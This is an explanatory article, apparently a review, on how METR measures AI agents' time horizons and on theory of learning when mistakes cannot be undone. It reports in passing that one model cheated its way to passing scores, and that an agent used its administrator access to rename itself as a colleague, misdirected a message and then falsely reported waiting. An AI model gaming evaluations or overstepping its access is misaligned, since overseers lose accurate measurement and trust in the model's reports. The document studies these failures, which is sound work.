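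*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if a curve like METR's is shallow enough, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Such a curve therefore cannot rule out either pattern within individual tasks. When Zhao simulated constant hazards on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value for AI agents.

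Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard changes during the task. An agent's chance of succeeding twice equals its chance of succeeding once on a task with twice the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. The single task that matches two successes is less than twice as long if the hazard rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

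Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. In the main analysis, the typical ratio for the strongest models was about 1.3 in the older data set and 1.4 in the newer one, which points to a rising hazard. Runs launched together might share faults that make their results agree and so lower the ratio. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the ratio was still significantly below 2 for all five of the strongest models in the older data set and for three of the five with enough data in the newer set. No model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. But the result for the newer data disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed a person. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

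Even a ratio below 2 does not prove that agents become less reliable as they work, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for an agent from the start. To distinguish this from errors that build up during a run, researchers would need to test agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. The running-sum experiment does this for one artificial task. Error rates rose during the run for models that answered directly, while reasoning before each answer removed the part of the rise that came from earlier mistakes.

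## How long a task trained agents can now complete

The success curves that Ord and Zhao analysed came from METR, whose tests are also the best-known evidence on how long a task trained agents can complete. METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled human, so models released years apart can be compared on one scale.

### How METR computes the 50% time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure and tracks results for new models. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful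 attempts, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns their results. The agent attempts each task six separate times, with a limit on time and tokens for each attempt. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

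The last step is to fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These values imply a b of about 0.8. The curve predicts 86% success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon and 14% on tasks ten times as long.

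A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. An agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

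| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
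| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so those rows are not exactly comparable with the last two. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

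GPT-5's horizon rose 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because the tasks changed. The estimated pace of recent progress also depends on the tasks. For models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one. Since 2019, it has doubled about every seven months on both suites.

The human times are another source of error. The forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons treating these times as uncertain rather than exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's timings are off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, which would put Claude Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2.3 to 12 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling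 time could also be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor would not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. On the same 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons thus required only a small gain in ability, but this was not true of the growth since 2025.

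### Why the 2026 suite cannot measure the strongest models

METR can only reliably estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time if the suite includes tasks that the agent usually fails. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Once an agent solves most of these tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. If the fitted curve has a slope b of 0.8, an agent that completes 18 out of 30 tasks of 16 hours each has an estimated horizon of about 27 hours, and one that completes 21 has an estimated horizon of 46 hours. METR therefore calls any value above 16 hours unreliable.

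Cheating makes this worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained a passing score by illegitimate means, and METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

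The three estimates range from less than a day and a half of work to almost seven working weeks, and the interval around the middle one extends beyond five years. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles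 every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is second-hand and rounded, but it fits the earlier series, since at that rate February's 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

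### Higher reliability and real work

Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, in that they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring covered the overall quality of the work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other fields, including self-driving and the use of computer interfaces. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed widely between fields.

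OpenAI has released data on the research tasks that its staff give to agents. Between March and the autumn of 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours, according to the technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These newer figures do not support Naam's initial reading of the 2026 figures as flat. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). OpenAI cautions that staff may have handed over different tasks as the models improved, which could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

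Naam now claims only that the length of real tasks that agents can complete is growing far more slowly than forecasters expected. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

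Those ratios probably overstate the gap in ability, for two reasons. First, Naam's benchmark figures for the newest models are projections from a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one fifteenth of the 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Second, METR's contractors start without knowing the project, and Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows the field well could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' task lengths refer to their own staff, much of the gap comes from timing different people.

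A long horizon on checkable software tasks does not guarantee acceptable work, even on ordinary office tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, all among the strongest available, on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Human time, steps and outside changes

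The time a task takes a person is only loosely related to the number of steps an agent has to coordinate. METR notes that agents often write a program in one go that a person would build piece by piece, so a task that takes a person a long time can be fairly short for an agent. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a repeated one-hour task rather than a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other.

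A run of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, is long because it contains a great many simple decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the runs that went off course to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops. The hard part is keeping track of orders and money over months of simulated time, which METR's measure was not built to capture.

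The number of steps in a run is not a reliable measure of task length either, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into an eighty-step run. Steps can also differ greatly in their consequences.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only renaming the account and sending the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

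Those two actions matter most if mistakes are permanent. An administrator could change the account name back, but nobody could undo the colleague's having read the message. Deleting the agent's memory of the last 80 turns would not reverse either action. A programming agent might make a thousand edits to a private copy of code without risk, while an agent that pays invoices can do lasting harm in one step. Measuring a task by the time a human would need or by the number of steps does not capture this difference.

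Restoring an agent to an earlier state is often not enough, even when the agent has done no outside damage. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Going back to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or standing rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

The first error typically came 18 per cent of the way through the run and usually became apparent only much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on it. This suggests that many long runs fail because agents neglect information they already have. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors. They studied only failed runs, so these figures do not measure how often agents fail.

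METR's tasks seldom test whether an agent can avoid lasting harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how the tasks differ from real work, which says that they involve no other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. That goes too far, since an agent that cannot finish a long task under forgiving conditions is unlikely to manage it under harsh ones. But a long horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence of competence in settings where a single mistake cannot be undone.

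### Training, software and fresh starts

Developers train these agents by gradient descent, first on text written mostly by people and then with reinforcement learning. The growth in task length from minutes to many hours is therefore good evidence that gradient-based training can produce agents that complete long software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

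It is harder to establish how much reinforcement learning contributed to this, because METR tests finished systems and does not remove one stage of training at a time. The pattern across tasks offers some evidence that it helped. Newsroom America relays that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is difficult to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Agents are strongest in the first kind of work and weakest in the second. But programming also has plentiful human-written examples to train on, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

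The surrounding software also affects the measured horizon, but only modestly in METR's comparison of two evaluation frameworks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with one framework and 6.0 with the other, while o3's was 94 and 78 minutes, respectively. On the new suite, there was almost no difference between the frameworks. Both gave the agent tools and managed its exchanges with them, so the comparison does not show what the model could do without that support.

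The software that runs agents can also cause failures that look like the agents' own. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these failures were labeled in the collection as the fault of other agents.

METR gives the agent a fresh start on every attempt, so a failure has no effect on the next run. If any failure ends a series of ten tasks, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each task completes all ten about 11 per cent of the time. If the agent can detect each failure and retry the task once, and the attempts are independent, it completes all ten about 66 per cent of the time. METR would record the same time horizon in both cases.

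## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

METR's agents, like most agents in training, start over after every failed attempt. An agent that works without resets may get only one attempt, and it cannot use what it learns from a fatal mistake. If it has neither prior knowledge nor help, no learning method can guarantee that it does well.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which.

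Suppose Heaven pays 1 point per step, Hell pays nothing, and the first step pays nothing either way. In world A, action 1 leads to Heaven. In world B, action 2 does. A learner that chooses action 1 with probability p has an expected regret over T steps of

(1 − p)(T − 1) in world A

p(T − 1) in world B

The probability p is the same in both worlds, because the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them. The two regrets sum to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin loses 500 points on average over 1,001 steps, and about 500,000 over a million steps. Its average loss per step never falls, however long it runs. If the agent could go back and choose again, it would lose only about 1 point, since it would know the right choice after one wrong one.

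The problem remains even if the agent has a safe third option. Suppose it can also wait, which earns the agent half a point per step and keeps both doors available. An agent that always waits never ends up in Hell, but it still earns about half a point less per step than an agent that knows the way to Heaven.

Prior knowledge helps. If the agent has good reason to be 99 per cent sure that action 1 leads to Heaven, its expected loss is a fiftieth of that of an agent that chooses by coin toss. The loss still grows with time, and only certainty would eliminate it.

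### The delivery robot's two routes

The delivery robot described by Baumann and colleagues faces a milder danger, a 1 per cent risk of destruction on each direct trip. A direct trip earns 90 points in 10 steps, and a safe one earns 80 points in 20. After n direct trips, the expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This can never exceed 8,910 points, while the safe route's total of 80n has no limit. Trip for trip, the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip. The direct route allows twice as many trips in the same time, so it stays ahead for longer when both robots work equal hours:

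| Time steps | Direct route, expected total | Chance of survival | Safe route, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 177 | 98% | 80 |
| 500 | 3,519 | 61% | 2,000 |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 15% | 7,600 |
| 5,000 | 8,852 | 0.7% | 20,000 |

The expected total therefore favours the safe route from about 1,900 steps onward. The average reward per trip is misleading because it leaves out the later deliveries that a destroyed robot can't make. The problem in this example is that the objective covers only one trip, not that it uses an expected value, although expected values can mislead at any horizon when rewards multiply rather than add.

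Discounting can shorten the objective's horizon in the same way. If each trip's points arrive at the end of the trip, the discounted return favours the safe route only when γ is above about 0.9992 (an effective horizon of roughly 1,200 steps). At the common setting of 0.99, and even at 0.999, an agent that maximises its discounted return perfectly will take the direct route until it is destroyed.

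The direct route is sometimes the right choice. If the robot's owner plans to scrap it on a known date, the robot maximizes its expected total by taking the safe route until about 800 steps remain and the direct route after that, when it has little future income left to lose.

These calculations assume that the robot knows the risk. A robot that has to learn it from experience has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 direct trips without an accident, and it would then have little evidence that the route was dangerous. If the accident happens, the evidence comes too late for the robot to use.

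### Guarantees that assume errors are recoverable

Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues describe three versions of this assumption, including that the agent receives periodic resets, as in most results on sample complexity, and that the environment is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Baumann and colleagues mention a weaker condition of this kind, which requires only that the agent can leave every bad state and reach the states that the best policy visits.

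The remaining version changes what counts as success by comparing the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, regardless of how it got there. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. This is a reasonable way to study learning if early errors matter little, but it also assigns zero regret to a robot that has crashed and can no longer move.

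Some algorithms are efficient only when they can recover from mistakes. Optimistic agents, for example, learn quickly because they seek out whatever they have not yet tried. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that this makes sense only if later gains can offset early mistakes. In Heaven or Hell, an optimistic agent that was allowed to wait would soon stop waiting and try one of the two doors.

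### Why an agent sure to become optimal must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that meeting even the lenient standard of success, asymptotic optimality, leads an agent into danger. An agent meets this standard if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. The strong version requires this to happen with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with random events.

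Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event that it could cause, such as its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability for that to be true.

The proof uses imaginary worlds with a delayed prize. Suppose a warehouse robot drives off the loading dock five times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. A program could simulate a world that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, after which the robot gets the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never makes a sixth attempt, its experience and behavior are the same in both worlds. In the imaginary world it passes up the prize forever, so it is not asymptotically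 optimal there. A robot that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore make a sixth attempt, then a seventh, and so on forever.

If each attempt carries at least a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction, a robot has at most about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

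The theorem assumes that the real environment keeps giving the agent recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed probability of success. It also assumes that there is no way to obtain almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The known asymptotically optimal agents explore so much that the result applies to them even without this second assumption.

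*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a theoretical agent of this kind, called Inq. Inq starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its rate of exploration falls to zero, but its beliefs become accurate enough for it to find the best policy. The proof applies only to agents that do not become ever more far-sighted as they age.

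The agent's destruction is certain in the limit, but the theorem puts no bound on how long it takes, and it may be very distant. Consider an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It explores infinitely often, but only about 14 times in its first million steps. If each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of destruction does not reach one half until around step 10³⁰.

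The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second action whose reward switches from 0 to 1 at an unknown step. The agent initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the switch will never happen. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the trial is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the switch is still to come falls to 1 in 103. Another trial would then lower the agent's expected value, so it stops exploring. It may never get the better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

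The theorem is a reason for caution about a goal that theorists have pursued, which is to build agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world. It does not predict how trained agents in general will behave. A neural network trained with policy gradients has no such guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it, though the network may still explore recklessly or fail to explore where it should.

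### What resets do in training

Trial and error works in simulators because a mistake that would otherwise be permanent lasts only until the next reset. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) formalizes this by distinguishing the task, which ends after a finite number of steps, from the learning process, which repeats such episodes endlessly. The last state of each episode leads to the start of the next, whatever the agent does.

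Huang proves that every policy has exactly one long-run distribution over states in this loop, provided that every episode starts in the same way and every policy has a finite average episode length. From any state, the agent eventually finishes its episode and starts again, and from the start it can reach any state that its policy ever reaches. The agent therefore can't get stuck in any state, so the learning process is ergodic in the sense used here even if the task has many fatal errors.

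The second condition rules out an agent staying in Hell forever in an episode that never ends. A time limit prevents this. If every episode of Heaven or Hell ends after 100 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly the first time loses 99 points and then chooses correctly in every later episode, so its total regret stays at 99 however many episodes it plays.

Resets also make it possible to measure rare dangers, using data that a single robot could never collect. If the delivery robot makes 10,000 direct trips in a simulator, about 100 will end in destruction, which is enough to estimate the risk to within about 0.2 percentage points.

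But training with resets can produce the wrong behavior if the episodes are too short. Suppose the designer trains the delivery robot in episodes of one trip each. The direct route has the higher average reward per trip, so successful training makes the robot take it. In its real job, where nobody replaces it, this robot will last 100 trips on average. The algorithm has solved the training problem correctly, but that problem differs from the job.

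Longer episodes correct this error, but they do not help with dangers that are missing from the simulator or modeled inaccurately. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after training, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in them. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot that may work in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. A policy trained for the best average over both places may be wrong in each. Training with resets therefore moves the problem of irreversible mistakes to deployment, where avoiding them depends on whether the training experience still applies.

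### Exploring only where there is a way back

Research on safe exploration studies how an agent can learn without taking fatal risks. Cohen and colleagues survey several approaches, including penalizing risk, learning from demonstrations and exploring in simulation first. In one of the best-known approaches, developed by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), the agent takes only actions that will probably allow it to return to its current state. Other methods restrict exploration to a part of the environment where every state remains reachable from every other.

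A robot that follows such a rule will not drive down a staircase it can't climb. The rule also prevents it from taking good irreversible actions, such as gluing two parts together or handing over a parcel. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would never go through either door.

Before trying to return, the agent also needs some way to judge whether it can. Moldovan and Abbeel use Bayesian inference, which starts from prior beliefs about how the environment works and updates them with evidence. If those beliefs give no probability to an unseen danger, the agent can't take it into account. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that this line of work did not provide regret bounds, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much reward the agent may lose by being cautious.

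Plaut, Zhu and Russell also describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that learns reversibility from recorded runs. If one state always comes before another, as an intact vase comes before a broken one, the agent infers that it can't go back. The method has no formal regret guarantee, and its data must include some irreversible changes, so it is better suited to learning from simulations, other agents or minor accidents than to discovering a fatal danger for the first time.

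These limits matter for robots that practise in the real world without resets. Such a robot can learn to undo its own work, for instance by putting a cube back where it found it, and then try again. If it pushes the cube off the table, someone has to pick it up. This mistake is acceptable in a laboratory because the environment is still recoverable with human help. The same training would not be acceptable if the object were fragile and irreplaceable.

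*Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that can do nothing in an unfamiliar situation instead of asking for help. It proves that the agent's average regret can fall to zero if its situations come independently from a fixed distribution, but the experience required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It also proves that no such guarantee is possible if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe place to begin exploring.

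### Asking a mentor

An agent can solve Heaven or Hell with a single question if it can ask someone who knows the right door. On longer tasks, the agent must work out when to ask, because asking at every step keeps it safe but teaches it nothing useful.

When mistakes can be fatal, an agent's total risk over its whole life has to be small, not just its average risk per step. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, and its error rate may still be falling. But if each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the agent has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving all of them.

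Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. This is true even if the agent can safely apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. To avoid catastrophe, the agent also needs a mentor whose behaviour is regular enough to learn.

This second requirement is easier to meet in a finite environment. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) derived a regret bound for an agent that has no resets and may face traps, but can delegate some decisions to an advisor. The agent considers a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states and actions. It repeatedly draws one of them at random, weighted by how plausible each is on the evidence so far, and plans as if it were the true one. A separate procedure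 decides when to delegate. Cohen and colleagues explain that the agent avoids traps because it takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. The agent can then do better than the advisor. For example, if the advisor picks at random among several safe actions, the agent learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor, then uses the rewards to find the best of them.

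This weak requirement fails in some environments with unlimited memory. Suppose an agent presses button a or b 1,000 times and then commits. Afterwards it earns one point for each time it pressed the right button, but it can't find out which button was right until it has committed. Each wrong press loses only one point, which isn't catastrophic, so an advisor who avoids only catastrophic actions may toss a coin each time. The agent learns nothing from these choices and can expect only about 500 of the 1,000 points, a large loss that it can't recover.

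Cohen and colleagues avoid the restriction to finite environments with an idealised agent called Mentee. It considers every computable environment and lets a mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choice. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and stops deferring to it. In a simple test environment with irreversible outcomes, it outperformed a weak mentor and agents designed to be asymptotically optimal. No real computer could run the exact version, because it requires beliefs about every computable environment.

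### A guarantee for states the agent has never seen

Real agents seldom see exactly the same state twice, so they can't wait until the mentor has shown them what to do in each one. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can still learn safely if similar states call for similar behaviour. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unfamiliar, unbounded environment where it cannot start over after a mistake.

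The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do, using the mentor's answers at randomly chosen steps. Before it acts on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, it takes the predicted action; otherwise, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

The check limits the harm from a wrong prediction. Suppose the mentor recommended turning left at one junction, and the agent turns left at another that differs from it by at most ε. Under the key assumption, local generalization, reusing the mentor's action from the first junction changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most Lε, where L is a constant. M such mistakes therefore add at most about LεM to the total risk.

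The agent can keep this total small by choosing a smaller ε when the planned number of steps, T, is larger. With a smaller ε, the agent asks more questions about unfamiliar states, but each mistake does less harm. If ε shrinks at the right rate as T increases, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

The regret, measured against the mentor starting from the same state, then grows no faster than about

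T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. It falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is extremely slow when n is large:

| Dimensions | Growth of regret | Steps needed to cut average regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ times as many |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ times as many |
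| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² times as many |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10²⁰² times as many |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. The bound on how often the agent asks for help shrinks at the same rate, so with 10 dimensions, cutting it tenfold also takes 10²² times as many steps. Over a million steps, the bound on average regret falls by less than half. A camera image has thousands of dimensions if each pixel counts as one, although a good representation might describe the same scene with far fewer.

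High dimension causes this slow progress, because the agent may need advice in every region of a large space. Irreversibility does not seem to make it worse. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for infinite environments in which every error is recoverable. The figures are upper bounds, so an agent might learn much faster in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples before deployment could significantly improve the bounds, since it would no longer have to ask questions throughout the whole space.

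Other assumptions may be harder to relax. The agent must know a suitable class of policies that contains the mentor's and observe the full state. It must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem. A self-driving car that mistakes a flooded road for an ordinary wet one would not ask for help, and the guarantee would not apply.

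### Why the limit applies to every learner

The Heaven or Hell argument applies however the agent learns, because it relies only on the agent having the same information in both worlds and therefore choosing action 1 with the same probability in each. The resulting limit on regret is no reason to prefer gradient descent, evolution, symbolic reasoning or a perfect Bayesian calculation over the others, unless one of them makes better use of prior knowledge or help.

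Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. This would work only if minor harms resemble fatal ones and the agent already has some reason to generalise from one to the other. A robot that has slipped on a wet floor can learn to avoid wet floors, but it learns nothing about high-voltage cables from slipping.

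Prior knowledge can also come from the designer, from simulated failures or, for a pretrained model, from text about other people's mistakes. A network can learn all of this through gradient descent before its first irreversible action. For example, a language model can learn from its training text that high-voltage cables are dangerous, without any trial and error.

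## When the expected reward misleads a single agent

An agent can learn from text about other people's mistakes that an action is fatal. Such text helps less when each action looks favourable on its own but repeating them ruins the agent, which can happen when gains and losses multiply. A longer horizon was enough to make the expected total favour the safe route for the delivery robot, but it makes the expected value more misleading when rewards compound.

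### The coin-toss game

Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory uses a simple betting game to show how the expected reward can mislead a single agent. Baumann and colleagues gave a version of this game to a learning agent, which starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction α of its wealth on a fair coin in every round. The agent gains 50 per cent of the stake on heads and loses 40 per cent on tails. Its reward is the change in its wealth.

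Expected wealth grows by a fraction ½(0.5α) − ½(0.4α) = 0.05α each round, so it grows fastest if the agent stakes everything.

After two rounds at full stake, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order. Over many rounds, wins and losses come up about equally often, so wealth shrinks by about 10 per cent every two rounds.

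The growth rate along one long run is

g(α) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α)

The logarithm turns a product of gains and losses into a sum, and the average term of that sum approaches g as the number of rounds grows. Growth is zero at α = 0.5 and highest at α = 0.25. The value 0.25 follows from the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly published in 1956.

| Stake α | Expected growth per round | Growth along one run | Typical (median) wealth after 1,000 rounds | Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds |
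|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.5% | +0.4% | 5,400 | 14,700 |
| 0.25 | +1.25% | +0.6% | 49,800 | 25 million |
| 0.5 | +2.5% | 0 | 100 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 1 | +5% | −5.1% | 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ |

An agent that stakes all its wealth every round needs at least 558 heads in 1,000 rounds to finish ahead, which happens about once in 7,000 runs. About half of its expected wealth comes from runs with 714 heads or more, which occur less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The expected value is correct, but a single agent has almost no chance of ending up with that much wealth.

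### What PPO learned to bet

Baumann and colleagues trained an agent on this game for 100,000 episodes using PPO, the standard policy gradient method, with its default settings. They then ran the trained policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each. The median run finished with 0.00025 points. The mean was 115 because a few lucky runs finished with far more points than the rest.

A constant stake of about 0.69 would produce that median, so the agent probably did not stake everything. Its stake was still well above 0.5, above which growth along a run is negative. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 points, still a tiny fraction of the more than 10¹⁶ points expected at a constant stake of 0.69.

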